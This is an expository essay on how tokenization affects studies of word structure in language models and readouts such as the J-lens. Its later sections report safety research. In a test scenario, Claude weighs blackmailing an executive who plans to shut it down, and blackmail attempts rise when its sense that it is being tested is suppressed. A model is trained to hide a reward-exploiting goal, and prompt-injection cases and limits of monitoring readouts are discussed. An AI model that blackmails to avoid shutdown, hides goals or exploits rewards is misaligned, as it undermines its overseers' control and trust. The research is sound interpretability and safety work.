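Turkish and Hebrew are a natural comparison because Turkish adds one ending after another, while Hebrew inserts a pattern into a root. In *Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms*, Samo and Merlo (2026) tested four verb forms in each language, including the passive and the causative ("make someone write"). They gave a small classifier a language model's vectors for a set of sentences, and it had to choose which of four candidate sentences had the verb that completed the set's pattern.

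In Turkish, the classifier did about equally well with a model that uses long tokens and one that cuts verbs into much smaller pieces. In Hebrew, token size seemed to matter a great deal. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.835 (1 is perfect) with AlephBERT, a Hebrew model that splits a verb into 1.3 tokens on average, but only 0.333, not far above chance, with a model that processes Hebrew one character at a time.

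Samo and Merlo conclude that very small pieces can obscure the link between a root and its pattern. That is plausible, but the models differ in more than their tokens. The one they call multilingual is ELECTRA-Base, which Google trained on English, so it may have failed because its training included hardly any Hebrew. Its success in Turkish suggests that a classifier can solve the Turkish version from recurring strings of letters. When the researchers replaced the sentences with single verbs, the gap in Hebrew narrowed sharply. The single characters evidently carried much of the information, but it was harder to extract from full sentences.

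*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the model the same and changing only the word parts. It tested GPT-4 on building Turkish words from either true morphemes or the fragments that its own tokenizer would produce. GPT-4 did about equally badly with both. Splitting words in the wrong places can change a model's judgments, as Haslett found, but it doesn't explain every difficulty a model has with complex words.

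### Shared tokens and human readers

Tokens that distort a model's ratings of similarity in meaning can still match units that matter to people. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, compared models and people on word pairs in 17 languages. They first checked the models against FastText, an older program that measures similarity of meaning from the contexts in which words occur. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with FastText's at 0.22 for words with no token in common, but only 0.05 for words that shared one. Unrelated words that shared a token tended to get overly high ratings.

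The same overlaps helped human readers. In French, people recognised "morphine" in 628 milliseconds after "aspirine" and in 690 after "conclusion". Much of that difference must come from meaning, but across the 17 languages, the first word sped up recognition of the second more when both ended in the same token ("ine" in this example) than when they shared other final letters.

Haslett and colleagues take this as a sign that tokenizers pick out letter groups that readers also use. A simpler explanation is that byte-pair encoding selects common strings, which readers also get more practice with. The analysis also compared shared tokens with other shared letters rather than with shared suffixes, so some of the benefit may have come from tokens that happened to be suffixes.

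### Predicting reading times

Psycholinguists also use language models to predict how long people spend on each word. They calculate the word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding text. People tend to read a word more slowly when its surprisal is higher. If a word consists of several tokens, researchers usually add up the tokens' surprisals. For example, if a model assigns "enc" a probability of 1/8 and "odings" a probability of 1/4 after "enc", their surprisals in base 2 are 3 and 2 bits. The surprisal of "encodings" is then 5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/32.

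The addition is mathematically sound, but the tokens may not be the units that take people effort to read. Nair and Resnik tested this by training three versions of a simple model on the same English text, one with whole words, one with GPT-2's tokens and one with morphemes. Each version predicted the next item from the four before it. The researchers then compared the surprisals with eye movements from 10 people reading newspaper articles and with reading times from 181 people who read stories one word at a time.

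All three versions improved the predictions by about the same amount. But GPT-2's tokenizer splits so few of these words that the overall result mostly compares whole words with whole words. When Nair and Resnik analysed the split words separately, token surprisal predicted reading times significantly less well than for unsplit words, while morpheme surprisal showed no such drop.

Surprisal also rose steadily with the number of morphemes in a word, as one would expect if each part takes some effort. With tokens, it jumped from unsplit to split words, then stayed about the same for words of two, three or four tokens. Nair and Resnik consider the morpheme pattern more realistic.

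Their models were much simpler than the ones inside chatbots. A model that uses only the last four items can't assemble tokens into words as GPT-2 or Llama does, and it loses earlier context whenever one of those items is a fragment. A large model might compensate for badly split words, so the result is a good reason to analyse split words separately but weak evidence about how large models would perform.

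In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose their own units instead of defaulting to the tokenizer's. They distinguish the pieces the model uses, the units whose predictability interests the researcher, and the stretch of text over which the researcher measures reading. For example, a researcher might use a token-based model to calculate the surprisal of each word, then compare the total for a clause with the time people spend reading it.

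Moving from tokens to units means adding up the probabilities of all the token strings that produce the same units:

p(u) = Σ p(σ), over every token string σ that corresponds to the unit string u

Suppose a model can write "don't" as "don" plus "'t", with probability 0.010, or as "do" plus "n't", with probability 0.002. The word's probability is the sum, 0.012, but the usual calculation counts only the tokenizer's standard split. There can be infinitely many relevant strings, so Kiegeland and colleagues represent the conversion from tokens to other units as a finite set of steps.

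Simpler conversions can go wrong. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, and some methods use that space to mark where words begin. Kiegeland and colleagues show that such a method treats "Hale" at the start of a text as a different word from "Hale" in the middle. A fixed rule for punctuation also fails, because a comma can separate clauses or be part of a number such as "1,000".

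Their advice to state the unit separately is sound, but they also call tokenization an implementation detail that should have no scientific importance. I agree when it comes to deciding what to measure, but tokenization still matters for explaining the numbers, because the model learned its probabilities from tokens, and Haslett's experiments show that token boundaries can influence its judgments. Converting the output to words changes how researchers add up the probabilities, but it can't remove that influence.

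### What carries over from people to models

There is strong evidence that language models represent whole words, fairly good evidence that they reuse inflections, and much weaker evidence that they reuse derivational affixes such as "un-" and "-er". People also seem to represent both whole words and parts, but this similarity is less useful than the methods psycholinguists developed to detect those representations in people.

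A word's frequency is as good a clue to whether it is stored whole in a language model as in a person, and researchers can measure it more accurately for models. They can count the words in training text such as the Pile, but can't know exactly which words a person has read. In both cases, frequency isn't conclusive, because a system can respond better to common words without storing each one whole.

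Controls like "corner" would be especially valuable. Reif and colleagues could add their "-er" vector to "corn" and check how Llama-3-8B interprets the sum. The vector stands for the letters "er" if the result is "corner", and for a meaning if the result is something like "a person who corns". Another test would split "corner" into "corn" and "er", and "brothel" into "broth" and "el", then measure how long each stem's meaning stays detectable through the layers. If "corn" stayed detectable for longer than "broth", the model would be treating "er" as a suffix, as people seem to do early in reading.

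The idea that whole words and parts can coexist also applies to language models. Llama-3-8B has an embedding for "walked" but can use "walk" plus a vector instead. A reader can respond as soon as one of the two routes finishes, but a standard model sends every token through all its layers, however easy the word is, so the idea of a race between routes does not apply.

For the same reason, a model has no equivalent of reaction time. Researchers can ask at which layer a word becomes readable, but the answer depends on the method. For example, decoding and patching give different layers for where a model assembles split words. A model's probabilities and error rates are easier to interpret, but they don't measure effort either.

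The largest difference is that people divide words themselves, while a tokenizer divides them before a language model receives them. People who take "northeastern" apart begin with its letters and can find "north" and "east". Llama-2-7b receives fragments that match neither, because its tokenizer splits words without regard to meaning. Receiving a word in pieces is therefore no evidence that a model decomposes it in the psycholinguists' sense. A model would show decomposition if it recovered "north" from those fragments, or "walk" from the single token "walked".

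People and models also learn differently. Children know many words by ear before they can read, and they learn from far less language than a model does. People seem to generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while GPT-J and GPT-4 depend more on how often each word occurs. The human findings are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments on models than for drawing conclusions about them.

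### An experiment to separate the accounts

A useful experiment would vary surface frequency, base frequency and token split independently. In existing models these factors vary together, because byte-pair encoding gives common forms their own tokens and splits rare ones. Researchers could separate them by training small models.

The researchers might choose 180 regular inflected words, with 45 for each combination of surface frequency (about 2 or 20 per million) and base frequency (about 40 or 400 per million). They would train three models on the same text, using tokenizers that differ only in whether and where they split these words. One model might receive "walked" whole, another as "walk" and "ed", and the third as "wal" and "ked". The researchers could rotate these treatments so that each word takes a different form in each model and each model has 60 words in each form.

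They would then ask each model simple questions about the words' meanings, once normally and once after removing the stem's direction from the activation at the word's last token. Four accounts predict different levels of accuracy.

| Account | Surface frequency | Base frequency | Token split | Removing the stem's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words only | Common forms do better | No effect | Any split harms rare forms most | Little harm |
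| Morphemes only | No effect | Common stems do better | "wal" + "ked" does harm, "walk" + "ed" does not | Harm to all words |
| Whole words and morphemes | Common forms do better | Helps rare forms most | "wal" + "ked" harms rare forms most | Harms rare forms most |
| Tokens as given | Matters only for unsplit words | Matters only for "walk" + "ed" | Large effect for common and rare forms | Harm only for "walk" + "ed" |

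Based on the results so far, the third row is the best guess for inflected words. Llama-2-7b had the most trouble recognising rare words as wholes, and Llama-3-8B could use a shared past-tense vector. But Haslett's "whimpering" result suggests that the fourth pattern would also appear to some extent.

Researchers could also delete sentences from the training text to make a common form rare, then see whether the model begins to rely on the stem. This experiment could show that frequency causes the change, because researchers would control how often the form appears, which they can't do with a human reader's past experience. As with frequency effects in people, the result couldn't prove that either the word or the stem has a separate entry. Small models may also handle words differently from large ones, so a clear result would need to be repeated in larger models.

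## What does a readout limited to single tokens hide or distort?

Language models can represent a word such as "northeastern" as a unit, although they read and write it as several tokens. A lens that returns only single tokens cannot return the whole word. It may return a piece of the word, a related word or nothing useful, and the reader has to guess which. The J-lens is a good method for studying such errors because it works well in many other cases and because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its successes and failures.

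### How the J-lens works

The J-lens estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to write. Slightly changing one number in an activation alters the vectors in the last layer, at the same token position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. If raising the third number in the activation by 0.01 raises the first number in a last-layer vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

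The Jacobian varies from text to text because the model puts the same information to different uses. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general tendency to say something, so they averaged the Jacobians from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J_ℓ. The lens uses this matrix in place of all the remaining layers, then applies the model's usual final step:

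lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ.

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row for each token. Each row is a direction at layer ℓ, and apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its row and the activation. J_ℓ changes the directions but not their number, so even a perfect J_ℓ would not provide a direction for "photosynthesis", which is not a single token.

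The readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to predicting the next token. In between, they often show steps that never appear in the model's output. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers.

### A concept without its own direction

A small example shows how a fragment can rank first. Suppose activations have three numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model represents photosynthesis as (2, 1, 3). If we ignore the rescaling step, the lens gives these results.

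| Token | J-lens direction | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phot" | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 88% |
| "leaf" | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 12% |
| "car" | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | Less than 1% |

If the whole word had its own direction, as long as the one for "phot" and pointing the same way as the activation, it would score about 7.5 and get 97% of the probability. Without that direction, the readout gives "phot" a high probability instead.

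The third number in the activation is the largest, but no token's score depends on it. Changing it from 3 to −3 might change the concept from photosynthesis to another, such as a photon, without changing the readout. Real models have more tokens than numbers in an activation, so every part of the activation usually affects the readout. But the part that distinguishes one concept from another may have only a small effect on each of many tokens with unrelated meanings.

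"Phot" scores well because the model has to write it before it can write the rest of the word. The later pieces tend to score lower because the model is likely to write them mainly after "phot" is already in the text. This also makes the J-lens hard to extend to whole words, because researchers would have to make the model write a word's opening tokens before they could measure how an activation affects the chance of the whole word.

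### Fragments and scattered parts

In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model was reading about the affair, the J-lens returned "leverage", "black", "compromise" and "scandal". A person can guess from the other words that "black" is the start of "blackmail". A program that searched the readouts for "blackmail" would have missed it, and one that searched for "black" would also return unrelated text, such as conversations about clothes.

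Fragments are a problem for interventions too. When asked for Tchaikovsky's nationality in a question that identified him only by two famous ballets, Claude correctly answered "Russian". Gurnee and colleagues changed the answer to "German" by swapping vectors for the whole names Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, which they built by averaging activations from passages leading up to each name. Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not work.

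A single-token readout can also split a phrase into separate parts. In another test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, and the readout contained "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". "Prompt" and "injection" belong together, because a prompt injection is text that someone plants in a document to manipulate a model that reads it. The readout doesn't link them, and a reader who didn't know the term might well connect "injection" with "poison". Because the J-lens returns an unstructured list, it also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, such as how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together.

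Scattered parts can still be useful to someone who knows what to look for. In his essay in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes that he would not have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the case. The readout suggested that explanation, which he could then have checked.

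### Concepts with no name to show

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They broke the activations down into J-lens directions and traced which ones influenced later ones. The direction for "doubled" contributed to 42, which suggests that the model combined "multiply" and "2" into a single operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

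In the last step, by contrast, the number 7 never appeared among the named directions, although swapping its direction did make the expected wrong answer more likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have combined "plus" and "7" in the same way. English has a word for multiplying by two but none for adding seven, so the J-lens could label only the first operation. If they are right, the difference between the two readouts reflects English vocabulary more than how the model calculates.

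That explanation is plausible but untested, and the first step of the same sum is a reason for caution. The readouts showed 21 as though the model had already computed it, and swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, even though both numbers have tokens. Apparently the model did this addition in a form that the J-lens doesn't read. So a concept can be missing from the readout for reasons other than the vocabulary.

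Small numbers are generally hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 attempts with countries, but in none of 48 with number words unless they doubled the strength of the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the directions that the lens reads, or it may represent "three" in its computations with a different direction from the one for the token "three".

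### Tokens that mark a kind of processing

A readout can mislead even when it contains a complete, familiar expression. Nanda and two collaborators gave the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. The J-lens returned Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and then "song" and "poem". The input's wording looks like prose, but the line break suggests verse. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much rarer and the genre appeared earlier.

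The same tokens, called meta-tokens, appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, often at punctuation marks, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. A reader who took them literally might think Qwen was about to output a question. Nanda's best guess is that they mark Qwen's attempt to identify the kind of text it is reading.

To test this, the team pushed activations away from the meta-token directions on six prompts with puns, rhymes or hints at wordplay. Qwen then recognised the context less often. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but after the intervention it recommended eggs for breakfast. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers had picked prompts with prominent meta-tokens, and removing the directions altogether had little effect. The tokens may also accompany uncertainty without helping to resolve it.

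Claude's readouts contain English tokens that seem to work in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, then began its reply for it with the option it had previously rejected. The token "BUT" ranked high in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as an objection that the model doesn't express. The token was not simply a forecast of what the model would write next, because in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

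Qwen's meta-tokens are visible because a single Chinese token can hold a short question. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states that no single token can express. If so, comparing readouts would make Qwen seem to monitor its own reading more than Claude does, when the difference might be in their tokenizers.

### Why readouts come out in English

When Claude answered a question in Chinese, its middle layers showed the English word "big", which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English. A token readout would favour English even if the model did not think in English, because many words in other languages have no token of their own. If a model used an Odia word that its tokenizer splits into many pieces, the J-lens could return only fragments of that word, and an English word with a similar meaning would probably rank higher.

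Even when words have their own tokens, their scores may not be directly comparable. Nanda points out that English and Chinese tokens for the same concept probably have similar directions, and that the English vectors may be longer because English tokens are more common. A longer vector produces more extreme scores. Suppose the English direction is (3, 0), the Chinese one is (2, 0.5) and the activation is (2, 1). The English token scores 6 and the Chinese token scores 4.5, although the activation is closer to the Chinese direction (a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.89).

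Swapping "big" for "long", which changed the model's Chinese answer, doesn't rule this out. If the English and Chinese directions overlap, intervening on one also affects the other. Nanda still thinks the evidence as a whole favours English as Claude's default, and expects Chinese models to use a mixture. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity instead of the raw score would remove the effect of vector length, but not the shortage of whole-word tokens in other languages.

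### A test of longer names

The main benchmarks for the J-lens can't show how much these errors matter, because they use only single-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made a separate set of 126 questions, each with an unspoken intermediate step whose name is one to four tokens long. They counted a readout as successful if the concept was among the top ten entries, and compared the J-lens with the whole-word vectors that had worked for Tchaikovsky.

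The J-lens found single-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts' names got longer. Averaging its scores over all the tokens in a name didn't help. The whole-word vectors succeeded about equally often whatever the length, but they were slightly worse than the J-lens for single-token concepts.

The researchers then tried 112 swaps, 53 between concepts with single-token names and 59 between concepts with multi-token names. A swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that belonged to the new concept. The J-lens again did much worse on multi-token names, while the whole-word vectors did not.

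The whole-word results suggest that the model did work out the concepts with longer names, even though such names tend to be rarer. Both methods read the same model on the same questions, so if those concepts had been missing from the activations, the whole-word vectors should have failed on them too.

The swaps are stronger evidence than the readouts, for a reason that lies in how they work. The method measures how much of each of two directions an activation contains, then exchanges the amounts. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions for the original concept and its replacement, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts, the new activation is

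h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂) × (v₂ − v₁)

If the activation contains neither concept, c₁ and c₂ are both zero and nothing changes. The swap therefore succeeds only if the activation contains more of the original concept than of the replacement.

It is less certain what the whole-word vector for Tchaikovsky represents. It comes from passages that lead up to the name, so it probably also contains information about Russia and ballet. Swapping it for Beethoven's could then change the nationality directly, without involving either composer. Gurnee and colleagues checked for a similar problem with J-lens directions. Swaps of an intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the two were separate. Whole-word vectors need the same check. Another test would be to make the same swap in questions about the composers' birthplaces, instruments and dates.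 If all the answers changed to fit Beethoven, information about nationality alone could not explain the changes.

Despite this doubt, the test supports the main conclusion. The activations contained something specific to each concept with a longer name. It influenced the answer, and the J-lens often missed it.

### Counting concepts

Token readouts also affect estimates of how much a model represents at once. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation as a sum of J-lens directions, adding directions until another one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the layers with meaningful readouts, they typically stopped at about 25 directions.

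Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the research, compare this with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they argue that reading concepts through output tokens may have inflated the model's count, because several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene.

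In another external commentary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues give the example of "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", which can all be separate tokens although they mean the same thing. They also point out that the count could be too low, because it leaves out any concept that has no token.

How much variants such as "dog" and "Dog" inflate the count of concepts depends on their directions. If the two pointed in exactly the same direction, the method would count them once, because including one would leave nothing for the other to explain. If their directions differed slightly and the model's concept of a dog lay between them, the method would need both and would count that concept twice. "Sheepdog" could count as two concepts ("sheep" and "dog"), one or none, depending on how its direction compares with those of the available tokens.

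Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the number of separate ideas is much smaller than 25. They showed the model lists of 80 words and checked after each word which list items ranked in the top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared across all the relevant layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

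Eighty words in the readout could represent a single idea, the category "animals". Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the readouts contain many tokens but few coherent ideas. That seems right, although counting ideas requires deciding whether a shark and a whale are one idea or two, and the lens provides no way to decide.

### How much of a concept do tokens capture?

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation consists of J-lens directions. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, took the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. The best combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in this vector. The cosine similarity between the vector and its approximation is therefore about 0.25, since the share of variance is the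 square of the cosine.

The figure of 6 to 7% depends on the list of tokens as well as the model. Giving the method more directions to choose from can improve the best combination of 16 but can't make it worse. If the list included the concept vector itself, the figure would rise to 100% without any change in the model.

But a lack of single-token names probably doesn't explain most of the other 93%. In the same experiment, the researchers swapped the concepts' own J-lens directions, so these concepts had tokens, and the combination of 16 could include them. The other 93% may be detailed knowledge about the concept, grammatical information or preparation for the reply. A vocabulary of phrases could name some of this, though nobody knows how much.

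The researchers then compared what the two parts do. In one experiment, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it answered questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

| What the researchers swapped | Replacement item among the model's top five outputs | Replacement's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own J-lens direction | 88% | 60% |
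| The part of the concept that J-lens directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The small part had most of the effect. In the second experiment, even the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the relevant J-lens directions in later layers. For concepts with token names, the J-lens therefore seems to capture most of what matters for reports and reasoning, even though it misses most of the variance.

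This conclusion may not extend to a concept like photosynthesis. If 16 tokens can't reproduce its whole-word direction, the method puts much of that direction in "the rest", even though the length test suggests that such directions affect answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with longer names and including whole-word vectors in the list.

### Do the results hold in other models?

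Nanda's team computed a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues got good results with just 10. Nanda's team then wrote new questions for the six kinds of task on which the J-lens had outperformed two other lenses in Claude.

| Task | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Answering in another language | Readouts and swaps both worked |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Worked |
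| Finding the concept that a text suggests | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high, so Nanda counts it as a success |
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

The fourth result matters most for the length test, which used the same kind of question. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. They involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be so closely related that swapping the country amounts to swapping the capital. The same doubt applies to Tchaikovsky and "Russian".

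Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes by the team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The vocabulary could also have contributed to the arithmetic failure. Many tokenizers split numbers into single digits, and a J-lens for a model with such a tokenizer has no direction for 21 or 42, even if the model represents them clearly.

The J-lens did much worse in an informal replication on GPT-2. In the smallest version, the logit lens beat it at predicting the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. In the next larger version, the logit lens did better in 22 of 23 layers, and the other was practically a tie. Fitting the J-lens on more text didn't change the outcome.

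This is less damaging than it sounds, because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, too, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at this task but the best at finding unspoken intermediate steps. If a lens shows "spider" when the model is about to write "8", it reveals an intermediate step even though it mispredicts the next token.

The GPT-2 test also compared how well the lenses predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, and this result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens formula includes effects on later tokens. But the formula measures how an activation would affect the model's output on average across many texts, which need not match what comes next in a particular text. The fit also seemed unstable. When it excluded the first 32 tokens of each text, the correct token's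 average rank in the early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400, which is still far worse than the logit lens.

The two replications suggest that the J-lens works on large models from more than one developer, but that it may not improve on the logit lens in a small one. They don't show whether GPT-2 has unspoken intermediate steps that a J-lens could find, because the test didn't cover them. Neither replication varied the length of names, so the evidence that longer names are harder to find comes only from Claude.

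### What a missing word means for safety monitoring

A safety team might use the J-lens to check whether a model is planning something it doesn't mention, and some evidence suggests this can work. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the readouts of a comparison model without the hidden goal.

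A missing word is much harder to interpret, and what we can learn from it depends on how often the lens finds the concept when it is present. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is considering a certain plan. The lens might detect the plan's key concept 80% of the time if the concept has its own token, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. Assuming no false alarms, a readout without the concept lowers the chance to about 2% in the first case (0.02 / 0.92) but only to about 8% in the second (0.08 / 0.98). These detection rates are invented, but the length test suggests that the lens does detect concepts without their own token less often.

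An automated investigator made this kind of inference in one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. A user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The investigator had to decide whether the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". It found no Russian-related tokens in the J-lens readouts, so it answered no. The benchmark counted this answer as wrong because a method that describes activations in free text had indicated otherwise.

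The investigator saw only the top 25 tokens from one layer, so the readout could easily have missed something. But "Russian" is a common word with a token of its own, so its absence was some evidence that the model had not yet made the connection. The free-text description may have been mistaken, and the experiment can't show which method was right.

A safety team can reduce the problem of word fragments if it knows which concept to look for. To detect whether Claude recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, Gurnee and colleagues used a list that included whole words such as "fictional" and "simulation" and pieces such as "fict", "hypoth" and "artific". Removing the directions for these tokens from the activations reduced the share of replies that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. Nanda cautions that the intervention may work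 partly by stopping the model from writing such words. Someone must also think of the concept before making the list, which is least likely for an unfamiliar plan.

Before relying on an empty readout, a team could measure how often the J-lens detects the concept by collecting texts in which the model clearly has to use it and checking how often the expected tokens appear. For "prompt injection", a hit might require both words. The detection rate would apply only to similar situations, because the same information can be present in a form that the lens doesn't read. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was working with a Spanish passage, Claude reported the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish. If a harmful habit were as automatic as continuing a text in the right language, the lens might show no sign of it, even if every relevant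 word had its own token.

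## How can a readout name words and phrases longer than one token?

To return "black hole", a readout needs an entry for the phrase and a direction to compare with the activation. Adding the entry is easy, but the direction is harder to get because the unembedding matrix only has directions for individual tokens.

### Why averaging token vectors fails

The simplest method is to add or average the vectors for "black" and "hole". This ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Sometimes both orders are real words. Google's Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and reversing the two tokens makes "mitad", the Spanish word for "half" (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024, *Frame Representation Hypothesis*).

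An average also can't contain anything its parts lack. Suppose activations have three numbers, "black" is (1, 0, 0), "hole" is (0, 1, 0), and the third number relates to gravity. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the model represents a black hole as (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), the cosine similarity is 0.30 with that average and 0.95 with a "gravity" token at (0, 0, 1).

### Words as ordered sets of vectors

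Valois and colleagues propose keeping a word's token vectors side by side, in order. A word with t tokens becomes a matrix:

W = [u(w₁), u(w₂), …, u(w_t)]

Here u(w) is a token's row of the unembedding matrix. If no vector in the set is a combination of the others, the set is what mathematicians call a frame. To compare two words A and B, with k_A and k_B tokens, the method matches their vectors position by position:

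ρ(A, B) = Σ_j (a_j · b_j) / √(k_A × k_B)

The vectors have length one, and the dot product includes a correction that brings it close to 0 for unrelated tokens. "Admit" scores 1 against itself. To score "admit" against "mitad", the formula compares "ad" with "mit" and then "mit" with "ad". If the two tokens are unrelated, the score is close to 0, so the method distinguishes the two words.

Because the formula matches by position, it compares "car" with "sports" in "sports car" and ignores the second word. The same problem affects how Valois and colleagues represent concepts. They average the frames in each group of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that links words in many languages. One group contains "car", "automobile" and the Spanish "coche". The first column of the average mixes the first tokens of all the words, so it depends on where the tokenizer cuts each one.

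The main evidence for the hypothesis is that more than 99% of the words in the database have linearly independent token vectors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two or three vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent, even when picked at random. Valois and colleagues also found that words match the frames for their own concepts better than random frames do, but those same words had helped define the concepts.

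They then used the frames to guide a model's writing. At each step, the program takes the model's most likely next tokens and picks the one that best fits a chosen concept. For example, if the options after "I like" were "beef", "football" and "fruits", the program would pick "fruits" for the concept "vegetarian". The guidance was stronger when the program had more options. This shows that frames can influence a model's output, although they measured this effect for only one concept, the contrast between "woman" and "man".

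The method is less suitable for reading an unspoken thought. It compares a frame of k vectors with the model's final vectors at the last k positions, which makes sense for a word that the text spells out across those positions, but an unspoken step like photosynthesis isn't spelled out anywhere. Even for words in the text, the evidence on detokenization suggests that the model combines the pieces into one activation at the last token. A readout of that activation needs a single direction for the whole word.

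### Learning a direction from contexts

The template lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides one way to name words and phrases longer than one token. It derives a vector for a whole word from what activations have in common when the word is about to come up, without using the word's tokens. The Tchaikovsky swap and the test of longer names both use these vectors.

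Gurnee and colleagues drew up a list of about 12,700 common words. For each one, they asked Claude to write short passages that stop just before the word and never use it. They varied the subject and style so that the passages would have little in common apart from the missing word. They then ran the model on the passages, averaged the activations at the last position, and calculated

t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ × (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

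Here, μ_w(ℓ) is the average activation for word w at layer ℓ, and μ(ℓ) is the average for all the words. The covariance matrix Σ_ℓ records how much each number in the activations varies between passages and which numbers vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Centring subtracts the overall average, μ(ℓ), to remove what all the passages share, such as breaking off mid-sentence. Whitening multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix to reduce the influence of components that vary a lot whatever the word is. Suppose activations have two independent components with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall average by (1, 0.5). Dividing by the variances gives (0.25, 2). The second component now counts for more because it usually varies little, so a shift of 0.5 is stronger evidence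 for the word.

Gurnee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect results like the J-lens's. If activations x follow a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma says that

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ × E[g(x) × (x − μ)]

Let g be the probability that the model outputs the word next. The left side is the average effect on g of a small change in the activation, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The right side is a whitened average that gives more weight to activations where g is high, which is roughly the template. The match is approximate because real activations don't follow a normal distribution and g depends on more than one activation.

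Swapping the two composers also worked in reverse, changing "German" to "Russian". The J-lens was slightly ahead on readouts of single-token names, but the template lens was ahead in a separate test with 50 prompts.

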